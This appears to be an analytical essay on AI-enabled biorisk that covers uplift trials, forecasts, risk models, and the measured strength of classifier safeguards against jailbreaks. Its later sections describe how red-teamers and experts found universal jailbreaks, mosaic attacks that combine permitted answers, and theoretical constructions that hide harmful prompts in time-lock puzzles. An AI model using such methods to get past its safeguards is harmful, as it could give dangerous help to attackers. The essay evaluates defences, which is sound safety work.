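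Novices in this study were about three and a half times as accurate with models, scoring 17% rather than 5%. The headline figure of "4.16×" more accurate is an odds ratio. Only ten people, none with a science background, did most of the short-answer tests. Nearly 90% of participants with models gave no indication of trouble getting past safeguards, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that the safeguards barely hinder misuse. This evidence is weak because the figure includes everyone who simply didn't mention a problem, and many questions from a standard test would not have warranted blocking.

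Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the two studies. If the odds ratio in the laboratory had been 4.16, about 23% of the AI group would have completed the core tasks, which is outside the range compatible with the trial. Blocked answers can't explain the gap either, because the laboratory participants used models without classifiers.

The best explanation is that the studies measured different things. A novice can complete a written test by copying down correct answers, but in a laboratory he also has to carry them out, notice when they are wrong and know what to ask next. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents to participants in the laboratory trial, and participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching.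 The advantage also disappeared in one long virology exercise done on a computer, where novices with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%. Everyone in that exercise had received the key scientific paper, so there was less for a model to find. A missing part of the instructions and some refusals by the models also make that result harder to interpret.

The laboratory trial is the better guide to what a novice working alone could do. Zhang's result may be more relevant to someone who already has bench skills but lacks specialist knowledge. Neither study tested an attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, tested the tasks separately, and warn against using their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

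### What developers say about newer models

Both studies used models now more than a year old. Anthropic assesses its newer models against two levels of chemical and biological capability, one for existing weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it treats Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the lower level and judges that it has not reached the higher one. It called the judgment about the higher level "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

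The successor came out on 1 September 2026 in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1, which is for general use and has extra safeguards in fields such as biology, and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with a different level of safeguards. A developer that releases one model in both forms is relying mainly on the safeguards to keep the public from using the model's full abilities in biology.

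MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds. This goes well beyond what Hong and colleagues observed in 2025. The models have improved since then, but a company can also treat a model as dangerous because it cannot rule the danger out, which takes much less evidence than a trial provides. Anthropic's own evaluation now concentrates on whether a model can replace or substantially speed up expert researchers. MCNAIR wants the company to develop new tests of this with third parties, run more evaluations with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. Without these, outsiders must largely trust a judgement that is admittedly unclear.

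### Asking forecasters for the whole risk

Some researchers ask people to estimate the final probability directly, rather than estimating each factor separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a July 2025 study by Bridget Williams and colleagues, who surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They asked about the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

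The median expert estimate was 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

In a scenario where AI has enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, the study's median expert put the risk at 1.25% without further measures. The estimate fell to 0.4% if governments required companies that make DNA to order to screen both orders and customers, and if leading models were also closed and protected against jailbreaks. The 0.4% should be compared with this 1.25%, not with the 1.5%, which comes from a different scenario. Because it reflects both DNA screening and AI safeguards, it is little guide to what AI safeguards could do alone. Keeping models closed also matters because an attacker could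 otherwise turn to an open-weight model.

A later survey gives some reason to doubt the 1.5%. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results of the laboratory trial were known. By then o3 had matched virologists in testing, yet the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. The respondents were different people, and the definition now also covered outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, which should if anything push the figure up. Perhaps people assign a higher risk to a striking test result while it is hypothetical than after it has happened.

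The respondents also predicted the trial itself, and most expected too much of the models.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists, who know the work best, gave the forecasts furthest from the result, though there were only 17 of them. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Individual forecasts also moved closer together, which may be partly due to people seeing each other's answers.

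Parry and colleagues also asked people to forecast the risk if a future trial found that 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, against 5% without. The median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in laboratory success only about doubled the forecast risk. This is reasonable if novices would still face the other stages of an attack. It also reflects the definition of "human-caused", which includes laboratory accidents unrelated to chatbots.

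### Building the risk up from the number of attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk by combining estimates of its components. It considers only individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic, and leaves out states and weapons such as anthrax. In its scenario, future AI enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps attackers plan well enough to satisfy a panel of experts. Its central estimates for three groups of people are as follows.

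| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make a virus: baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Able to make a virus: with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try in a given year, per million: baseline | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Would try in a given year, per million: with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

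He then allows for some attackers being caught or stopped, gives each remaining attempt a 20% chance of growing into an epidemic, and estimates that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people. With AI and no further safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. The difference of 12,000 deaths a year is the uplift from AI, which safeguards would have to prevent.

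In this model, the number of people who could carry out the work rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people lack a biology PhD, and Righetti assumes that such people are much less likely to try. Dario Amodei, by contrast, worries that chatbots will bring skill to people who have more malice than trained biologists do. If he is right, the rates in the last row are too low. Righetti does assume that AI doubles the rate for two of the groups, while Clymer and colleagues assumed no such effect.

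The printed 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths implies 3,750 expected deaths, but he reports 2,000. This is probably because he ran simulations that drew each input from a range, and the table summarizes each quantity separately. The figures with AI are off by the same factor, so the sevenfold increase is unaffected.

Righetti's ranges are very wide, with a 90% interval for deaths with AI of 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their own median estimates were a rise of 2,000 to 8,000 deaths, half of his increase. Righetti also considered a worse case in which AI helps to discover new viruses, with an expected toll of 50,000.

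Nobody has shown that AI has reached Righetti's main scenario. He was also a senior researcher on the laboratory trial, which found no clear gain in core tasks that were simpler than making influenza. Mid-2025 models therefore probably fell short of his scenario. Anthropic's statements make it harder to be confident that models from 2026 also fall short.

### The numbers that nobody can measure

Trials can inform one factor in all these calculations, the change in the chance that someone succeeds at the technical work. Almost all the other inputs are judgements about how many people will try, how long they will persist, how often a release would become an epidemic, and how many people would die.

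The number of attempts is the weakest of these estimates. Righetti's baseline implies that about 30,000 biology PhDs could make a virus and that 0.3 per million of them would try each year, or roughly one attempt every 110 years. No historical record could distinguish this rate from one three times higher or lower, and any error in it changes the expected deaths proportionally. He draws on case studies of past bioterrorism and comparisons with other rare events, which help exclude absurd values but can't establish the rate precisely.

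The forecasts look more solid than they are because their medians are close together, at 0.3% in both surveys, 0.15% for Righetti and 0.1% for his reviewers. But the numbers ought to differ, because the surveys include accidents and Righetti counts only deliberate attacks by individuals or very small groups. The studies are also not fully independent, since Williams worked on both surveys and Righetti thanks her and her institute for help with his study. Within the survey of 77, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread that the median does not show.

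The ratio of risk with AI to risk without it is easier to estimate reliably than total risk. If AI leaves the number of attempts and the deaths per attack unchanged, both cancel out of the ratio, leaving only the chance of success, which trials can measure. A developer could therefore learn with some confidence that a safeguard removes nine-tenths of a model's uplift and still not know whether the remaining tenth amounts to ten deaths a year or 10,000. Applying a risk threshold stated in deaths per year requires an estimate of the total.

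## What tests of current safeguards show

People have to try to break a safeguard before its developer can claim that it removes nine-tenths of a model's uplift. Anthropic recorded one serious failure in 198,000 red-team attempts. This is weaker evidence of near-perfection than it seems, because one failure is very little data and an "attempt" in that test was not the same as a dangerous request.

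### How the classifiers work

Running a second large model over every message would take a lot of compute, so Anthropic and OpenAI both check traffic in stages. The first stage uses little compute and screens every exchange, and a more compute-intensive stage then checks the exchanges the first flags.

Anthropic uses a linear probe for the stage that needs little computation. A language model computes a large set of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score for how likely the exchange is to be harmful. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from the 2026 *Constitutional Classifiers* paper, based on open-weight models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations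 per token, while a small separate classifier needs about eight billion. Anthropic averages the score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token doesn't set off an alarm.

When the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a stronger classifier, which Anthropic made by further training Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. This classifier assesses the answer together with the request, because an answer can look innocent without the question that prompted it. The system then combines the two scores:

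final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Higher scores mean more danger, and the system blocks the answer if the final score is above a cut-off. In an invented example where the cut-off is zero, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give a final score of −0.25, so the system lets the answer through without telling the user that the probe flagged it.

Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month starting 1 December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or one query in 2,000. Anthropic can set the probe's threshold low because escalating an exchange doesn't inconvenience users. But an exchange that the probe fails to escalate never reaches the stronger classifier.

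The system flagged 0.05% of all queries. Anthropic describes these as refusals of harmless queries, but some may have been dangerous, so the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%. That is an average across all users, and the rate for biologists could be much higher.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast first-stage classifier that decides whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, the two areas with special safeguards. Anything it flags goes to a "safety reasoner", a model trained to place the answer in a taxonomy of threats and block it if the category is high-risk. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's activations and can pause an answer partway through while a separate check runs. Recognising that a message is about biology is probably easier than recognising that it is dangerous, so a topic filter should miss fewer dangerous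 exchanges at the first stage. However, the second stage then has to examine a lot of ordinary biology.

OpenAI trains the model's own refusals separately from the classifiers, to make the two less likely to fail on the same requests.

### Anthropic's results, 2025 and 2026

The first version of Anthropic's system dates from February 2025 and protected 2024 models. In the announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic reported that 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them.

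Anthropic had also asked people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions in detail. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

A public challenge followed, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. The failure rate depends heavily on the denominator. Anthropic counted 339 participants who got past at least one question, and together they had more than 300,000 chats with the system. In total, 13,960 people tried the challenge, in more than 800,000 chats. The rate is therefore one universal jailbreak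 per 339 participants who got past at least one question, or less than one per 800,000 chats overall.

Anthropic published results for the successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, in January 2026. The *Constitutional Classifiers* paper describing it, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR the same year, compares four systems under roughly the same kind of attack. Testers received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of key points, and an answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

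| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per thousand | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system: separate checks of request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier: one check of request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Cascade: a small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Final system: probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0 |

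The paper defines a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of target questions in a domain. The one vulnerability in the final system worked on at least six of the eight questions, which seems to meet that definition. The paper still reports no universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning that no attack worked on all eight. Anthropic's public statement that no red-teamer has found a universal jailbreak seems to hold only in this stricter sense.

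In 569,000 attempts, nobody in the bounty programme found an attack on the cascade that answered all eight questions. But according to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final system has a different first stage and may not share the weakness. The final system's record is also clean, but it rests on about a third as many attempts, and the cascade's clean record did not mean it had no universal jailbreaks.

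### What a count of rare failures can prove

Suppose a safeguard fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. It passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large enough to make that probability less than 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so a clean record rules out such values of p with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that a safeguard fails less than once in 100,000 tests, a developer needs about 300,000 tests without a failure. To show one in a million, it needs about three million. A single failure along the way raises the requirement to about 4.7 million.

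The final system failed once in 198,000 attempts, which gives a 95% range for its true failure rate of about one in eight million to one in 36,000. Even if every attempt were a fair and independent test, this result could not show that the system beats Heidecke's "one in 100,000".

The final system's measured rate is less than a third of the older system's, but the difference is not statistically significant. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final system, and at the older system's rate they would have found 3.7 on average. If the two systems were equally strong, an exact test gives a probability of about 0.15 for a result at least this favourable to the final system. Researchers usually require 0.05 or less before they call a difference established.

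The cascade is a fairer comparison, because Anthropic changed the programme's rules before testing the cascade and kept the new rules for the final system. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the same test gives a probability of about 0.5. These counts therefore do not distinguish the final system from the cascade, which experts broke.

The evidence for the general design is better. The three newer systems all assess the answer together with the request, and together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. If the newer design made no difference, a result this favourable would occur about 4.5% of the time. This is moderate support at best, since pooling the systems after seeing the results makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The final system may well be much better than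 the older one, but the test was too small to establish that.

### What counts as an attempt

These calculations treat every attempt as an independent test of a dangerous request, which is far from what happened. Anthropic's count of 198,000 includes every query from any tester who had more than 5% of their queries refused, so many of those queries could have been harmless.

The attempts were also closely related to each other. The 198,000 attempts took 1,736 hours, an average of one every 32 seconds. People do not have new ideas that quickly, so most of the attempts must have been small variations on earlier ones or the output of scripts. If they were all variations on 400 ideas, and each idea worked in every variation or in none, the test would have 400 observations instead of 198,000. Even a perfect record would then show only that fewer than about one idea in 130 works.

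Before testing the cascade, Anthropic stopped deducting testers' queries from a limited credit. This was sensible, but people send more variations of the same idea when queries don't use up credit, which lowers the number of vulnerabilities found per thousand queries even if the safeguard is no better.

Another result in the same *Constitutional Classifiers* paper suggests how much the failure rate depends on what is counted. Anthropic tested a probe on its own on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to get harmful information. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, or 14 per thousand, which is nearly 3,000 times the final system's 0.005 per thousand. The final system does better than a probe alone, but not by nearly that much, so most of the gap must come from the counting. The 1.4% is a miss rate for single attacks, while the 0.005 is the number of methods found that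 work on at least six questions, per thousand queries sent by everyone looking for one.

A developer that wants to know how often dangerous requests get through should use something like the first number. The second is more relevant to the risk of a universal jailbreak, but it would be more informative if its denominator were the number of distinct ideas or the number of testers.

### Testers and attackers

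Even a perfect count of independent attempts would describe only the people who took part in the test, because nobody can draw a random sample of future attackers.

In some ways the tests were harder on the safeguards than real use would be. Participants in the 2025 challenge learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic pointed out that an attacker would have to try the instructions in a laboratory to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, while in normal operation it could investigate people who set them off repeatedly and repair weaknesses as they appeared. In the later programme, testers received sample questions with the grading criteria, and the top reward rose to $35,000. OpenAI told its outside testers which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, and some of its internal red-teamers could inspect the model's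 reasoning and the safeguard policies.

In other ways the tests were easier on the safeguard. Attackers can keep working after a bounty programme ends, for as long as the model is available, and can learn from whatever others publish. Anthropic also paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions, so testers had less reason to develop or report a method that worked on only two or three, though two or three answers might be all that a particular attacker lacks.

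These tests could overstate or understate the risk, because the testers' skill may differ from that of real attackers. People who enter jailbreaking contests are probably better at it than most would-be attackers, and a novice who wanted a weapon might give up within a day. But the experts who broke the cascade were evidently better than the contestants, and one person with that skill could get less skilled attackers past the safeguards by sharing the method.

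Anthropic found during development that bugs in the software around a classifier can amount to jailbreaks, because even a perfect classifier does nothing if a configuration error stops it from running. Testing one installation on one date cannot rule out bugs introduced by later updates.

These biases run in both directions and nobody knows their sizes, so no sensible correction factor can turn a red-team rate into a rate for real attackers. The interval from 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand covers only uncertainty due to chance, and the uncertainty about who attacks could easily be larger.

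### Fixed test sets and adaptive attackers

A fixed test uses the same list of prompts for every system. It takes few resources to run, is repeatable, and can cover many topics. Adaptive testing, where the attacker adjusts to each response, generally finds more failures.

OpenAI's results for two models released in 2026 show how much a score can depend on the list of requests used in the test. The table gives the share of dangerous biology requests that each model refused or otherwise handled safely.

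| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe requests from OpenAI's general refusal test, model alone | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Severe requests with jailbreaks written against earlier models, model alone | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Requests that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse, with safeguards | 66.2% | 82.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol handled 94% of severe requests safely on one list and 10% on another. OpenAI says the low figure is expected because automated attackers wrote those prompts to defeat its earlier models. For the same reason, Astra's 98.2% mostly shows resistance to attacks that worked on its predecessors. OpenAI drew half of the prompts from an attacker kept out of Astra's training, so the score does not reflect memorization alone. The test does not show how Astra would do against attackers who had practised on it.

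The first two rows leave out OpenAI's classifiers, so the complete product should do better. The results from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, include safeguards, but Astra still let through about 17% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal. This is not necessarily a 17% miss rate, because SecureBio and OpenAI may disagree about which requests should be refused. SecureBio also noted when testing GPT-5.6 Sol that the answers a model gives instead of refusing can vary widely in risk. Astra was also stricter than GPT-5.6 Sol with harmless requests, allowing 95.3% of SecureBio's benign examples compared with 99%.

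The usual measure for a monitor is recall, the share of dangerous examples that it flags (one minus the miss rate). OpenAI tests its two-stage monitor on a separate fixed set of examples, which specialists checked. The set contains borderline or plausibly dangerous conversations from real traffic, cases that OpenAI's investigators wanted the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour that OpenAI had not yet seen in use. On this set, the safety reasoner performed about as well as the version for GPT-5.5.

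Recall on a set like this could be lower or higher than recall in use. The examples are harder than average, which lowers measured recall. But OpenAI had already noticed all the real conversations in the set. If it has entirely missed some kind of dangerous conversation, the set will include that kind only if someone thought to invent an example, and leaving it out raises measured recall.

OpenAI also tested Astra with automated attackers that adapted to the model's answers over several turns. When the attackers are allowed n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This reflects how a persistent attacker keeps retrying much better than a fixed list of prompts does. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers quite different from those in its training.

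Four private companies also tried to jailbreak Astra with its safeguards on, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. By the rule of three, the strength of this evidence depends on the number of independent efforts. One measured part of OpenAI's own automated red-teaming used computing time equivalent to 200,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip. That effort was large, but it covered both cybersecurity and biology, and nobody knows how to convert chip-hours into hours of work by a skilled attacker.

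### Hours of effort as a measure

OpenAI thinks any model based on deep learning will likely have some universal jailbreaks, and it aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. Its system card for GPT-5.6 likewise describes safeguards meant to make prohibited activity "more difficult, uncertain, and detectable". Hours of effort measure success at this more directly than a failure rate per attempt does, and the safety case by Clymer and colleagues also requires them as its input.

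The final system's test supports at least three estimates of how many hours the system takes to break. The tester who found the vulnerability reported spending 30 hours on it. All testers together spent 1,736 hours and found only that one. Nobody found an attack that got answers to all eight questions, which by the rule of three is compatible with one such attack for every 580 hours of similar work, or about 15 weeks of one person's full-time effort.

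The 30-hour figure is the most alarming of these and the least representative, since it describes only the person who succeeded. Average discovery times have the same flaw, because they leave out everyone who worked for weeks and found nothing. The *Constitutional Classifiers* paper also notes that 30 hours was the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. That comparison favours the system with the fewest discoveries, because the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single one, even when the systems are equally hard to break.

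Total hours per find avoids this problem by including the failures. With only one find, it is still very uncertain, with a 95% range of about 310 to 69,000 hours. It also doesn't show progress since 2025. The public challenge produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If the final system were as easy to break as the one in the challenge, testers would have had a 63% chance of finding no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours. The comparison is rough because the challenge used a different set of questions and an automatic grader, but it gives no reason to think that the newer system takes more hours to break.

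The total also counts every tester's hour equally. If one tester in 50 has the skill to find a jailbreak in 30 hours and the others never will, the group averages about 1,500 hours per jailbreak, but an attacker with that skill needs 30. A developer would learn more by reporting the hours separately for beginners, experienced jailbreakers and specialists with automated tools, along with the number of people in each group who failed. Anthropic estimated the 1,736 hours from activity logs in five-minute blocks, which probably leaves out time people spent thinking away from the system.

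Automation will make human hours harder to interpret. The experts who broke the cascade used automated tools, and OpenAI says that its newer automated attackers achieve more with the same amount of computing. A safeguard that takes a person 1,000 hours to break this year could take the same person 50 hours next year with a better tool, even if the safeguard hasn't changed. Money is a somewhat better unit because it can include both wages and computing, but measurements in money go out of date for the same reason. Whichever unit a developer chooses, the result applies to the tools testers had at the time, and the developer needs to measure again when the tools improve.

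## Whether safeguards can be made near-perfect

Better testing can measure a safeguard's failures but cannot remove them. Some researchers argue that filters must fail however much developers improve them. Most of their arguments concern guarantees against every possible attack, but near-perfection is a lower standard because it allows occasional failures.

### The same request from different people

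A filter that sees only text has to treat identical requests the same way. If 1,000 vaccine researchers and one attacker send the same question word for word, the filter, however sophisticated, must either answer all 1,001 or refuse them all. Suppose 2% of dangerous requests are worded identically to legitimate ones. If a developer answers those requests, its miss rate is at least 2%, which is 2,000 times Heidecke's "one in 100,000". Refusing them prevents those misses but also turns away every researcher who asked the same questions.

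The argument proves only that a developer cannot keep both misses and false positives low by looking at the text alone when honest and dangerous requests have the same wording, not that misses are unavoidable. Developers can usually also look at the rest of the conversation, the account's history and sometimes the user's verified identity. A longer record helps tell users apart, because two people with different aims may well ask the same question once but are unlikely to ask the same 200 questions.

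More evidence helps only up to a point. Anthropic had thousands of messages from the virus researcher whose account it banned, and it still described the work as dual-use. Some intentions probably don't show up in a research record until very late.

### Harmless answers that add up

An attacker may not need any answer that a filter would block. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a mosaic attack, in which a user collects permitted pieces in separate conversations and assembles them into something the filter would have blocked. The filter does not catch the combination because it checks each piece separately.

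A year later, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed judging a safeguard by what the attacker learns. If his confidence in the right answer to a forbidden question is p₀ before he uses the model and p₁ afterwards, the leakage is

p₁ × ln(p₁/p₀)

An attacker whose confidence rises from 10% to 90% gains about 1.98 units. If it rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, also a ninefold increase, he gains only 0.02 because he still knows almost nothing.

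Glukhov and colleagues prove that if a developer limits the expected leakage from each answer to ε, then k answers leak at most kε, plus a term for how much the answers depend on one another. In the simplest case that term is zero, and the developer must limit each answer to 0.05 units to keep the total for 20 answers within one unit. One way to do this is to withhold answers at random. If the most revealing answer would leak a full unit, the system can answer only 5% of the time, and an honest user gets 5% of the usefulness.

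A safeguard that withheld answers according to how much they mattered would do better than one that withholds them at random. But the paper also proves that under any safeguard that bounds leakage in this way, honest users can learn a lot only if what they want to know differs from what the attacker wants to know. In vaccine research, honest users and attackers often want some of the same information.

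The 2024 paper includes an experiment on models of that time, using multiple-choice biology questions as a proxy for weapons knowledge. A safety filter had flagged all of these questions. Automated attackers that asked only innocent-looking questions gained about twice as much information as attackers that used a standard jailbreak, and they set off the filter less than a third as often. The experiment shows that information leaks, but not how useful it would be, because choosing the right option from a list is much easier than planning laboratory work.

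The 2023 paper itself contains the best reply. Every forbidden text consists of harmless letters, but a model that supplies the letters reveals nothing, because only someone who already knew the text could put them in the right order. Similarly, a mosaic helps only an attacker who knows how the pieces fit together, and a novice mostly doesn't. A novice could also ask the model how to assemble them, but that request is easier to recognise as dangerous than a request for a single piece.

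A developer can also monitor accounts across conversations, which is meant to give the safeguard a memory of earlier ones. The theorem on adding up leakage assumes separate conversations and no such memory. An attacker can respond to monitoring by spreading questions over several accounts or several companies' models. The mosaic argument is therefore strong against filters that judge one message at a time, but weaker against a whole system of safeguards facing someone who doesn't know what to ask.

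### What the theorems prove

Glukhov and colleagues also tried in 2023 to show that filtering by meaning is impossible in principle. They start from Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no procedure can decide for every computer program whether its behaviour falls in a forbidden class. They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. The theorem also applies only to programs, not to laboratory instructions.

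Their other proof assumes that a user may know a private code that the filter doesn't know. Any innocent-looking text could then encode a forbidden one. If the filter must block every text that the user could decode into something forbidden, it has to allow everything or nothing. The proof is valid, but only for a filter that must rule out every conceivable code. In practice the user has to tell the model which code to use, and a safeguard can watch for that. Glukhov and colleagues also say they did not consider safeguards that read a model's internal state.

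The most developed result is by Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their main theorem concerns filters that check prompts before the model sees them, and it makes four assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model, because a filter as powerful as the model would be too expensive and would need a safeguard of its own.
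- The filter's designers can send the model prompts and study its answers, but the filter cannot look inside the model.
- Innocent users send a great variety of prompts, so there is plenty to hide among.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can set quickly but that nobody can solve without a fixed amount of work.

Solving the classic time-lock puzzle means computing r^(2^t) mod n, which is done by starting with a number r and squaring it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. Cryptographers believe there is no shortcut for anyone who doesn't know the two prime numbers whose product is n. The puzzle's creator chose those primes, so they can compute the answer quickly.

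Under these assumptions, Ball and colleagues prove that, for at least one model, harmful prompts can be written so that no fast filter can tell them from innocent ones. The harmful request is hidden in a puzzle, which is itself hidden in ordinary-looking text. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but the filter does not. If the model also shares a secret with the attacker, the result extends to every filter that runs in a feasible amount of time.

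The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that Claude or ChatGPT is one. The model in the proof has a built-in routine for finding and solving hidden puzzles, and Ball and colleagues accept that this is contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography often become real ones, citing a flaw in Ethereum contracts that thieves used in 2016 to take more than $60 million. That is a good reason not to trust a model of unknown origin behind an external filter, but a weaker one for a developer that trains its own model and can check what the model does with strange inputs.

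Anthropic's current system also falls outside the theorem, because its first stage reads the model's internal activations. The system could still be insecure, but this proof can't show that it is. The theorem also gives no failure rate. A filter could stop every request from real novices and still be unable to detect the prompts in the proof.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check answers, even when the filter runs longer than the model. In their proof, a judge that neither the model nor the filter can consult determines whether an answer is harmful. That might describe a business plan whose bad effects appear years later, but it fits instructions for a novice poorly, because a classifier can also read any answer that a novice can read and follow.

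They conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model. The theorems support only the narrower claim that no outside filter can be guaranteed to work for every possible model.

### Attackers who move last

In practice, a developer has to release its safeguards before it knows what attackers will try. Anthropic concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is "probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust" to jailbreaks.

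The post is about cybersecurity, but the events behind it show how the problem arises. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. By 12 June the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past them, and it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, and the model returned on 1 July. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

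Anthropic described the bypass as minor because it reached only into the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks on purpose, and because weaker models could find the same software flaws. But the 99% figure applies to one known method and gives no information about the next one. If every repair adds some false positives, a long series of repairs could also block many harmless requests from honest users.

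The developer of a closed model also has the advantage of being able to update its safeguards after release. It can see failed attempts, change its classifiers without telling anyone, and pay outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic says it aims to find major jailbreaks before malicious users do. Whether it can depends partly on how many skilled people are looking on each side, which a developer can influence by paying people to look.

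The common saying that a defender has to be right every time and an attacker only once is true of someone looking for a single gap in a filter. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a blog post, uses it to compare biosecurity with computer security, and cites an August 2025 RAND report that found biology today favours the attacker. The saying is less true of the whole attempt, because the attacker has to get through every stage and the defenders need to stop him at only one.

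### Which attackers, and at what price

A safeguard can be near-perfect against novices without being near-perfect against governments. Steph Guerra of RAND thinks model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not by themselves slow a sophisticated state that has a bioweapons programme. Such a state employs its own specialists and can train or steal a model, so a refusal hinders it little and an answer adds little to what it could already do. Because near-perfection concerns added risk, a safeguard may meet the standard even if it completely fails to stop a state.

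This becomes less reassuring as models improve. If Anthropic is right that an unsafeguarded Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, then the people best able to break a safeguard also have something to gain from doing so. Anyone who claims that a safeguard is near-perfect should therefore specify which attackers the claim covers.

Developers can also let fewer dangerous requests through by blocking more requests overall, but this blocks more harmless ones too. Suppose a classifier's scores for harmless and dangerous biology requests are normally distributed, with averages of 0 and 3 and a standard deviation of 1 for each group. If the developer sets the cut-off so that 1% of dangerous requests get through, the classifier blocks 25% of harmless ones. To let through only one in 100,000 dangerous requests, it has to block about 90% of harmless ones.

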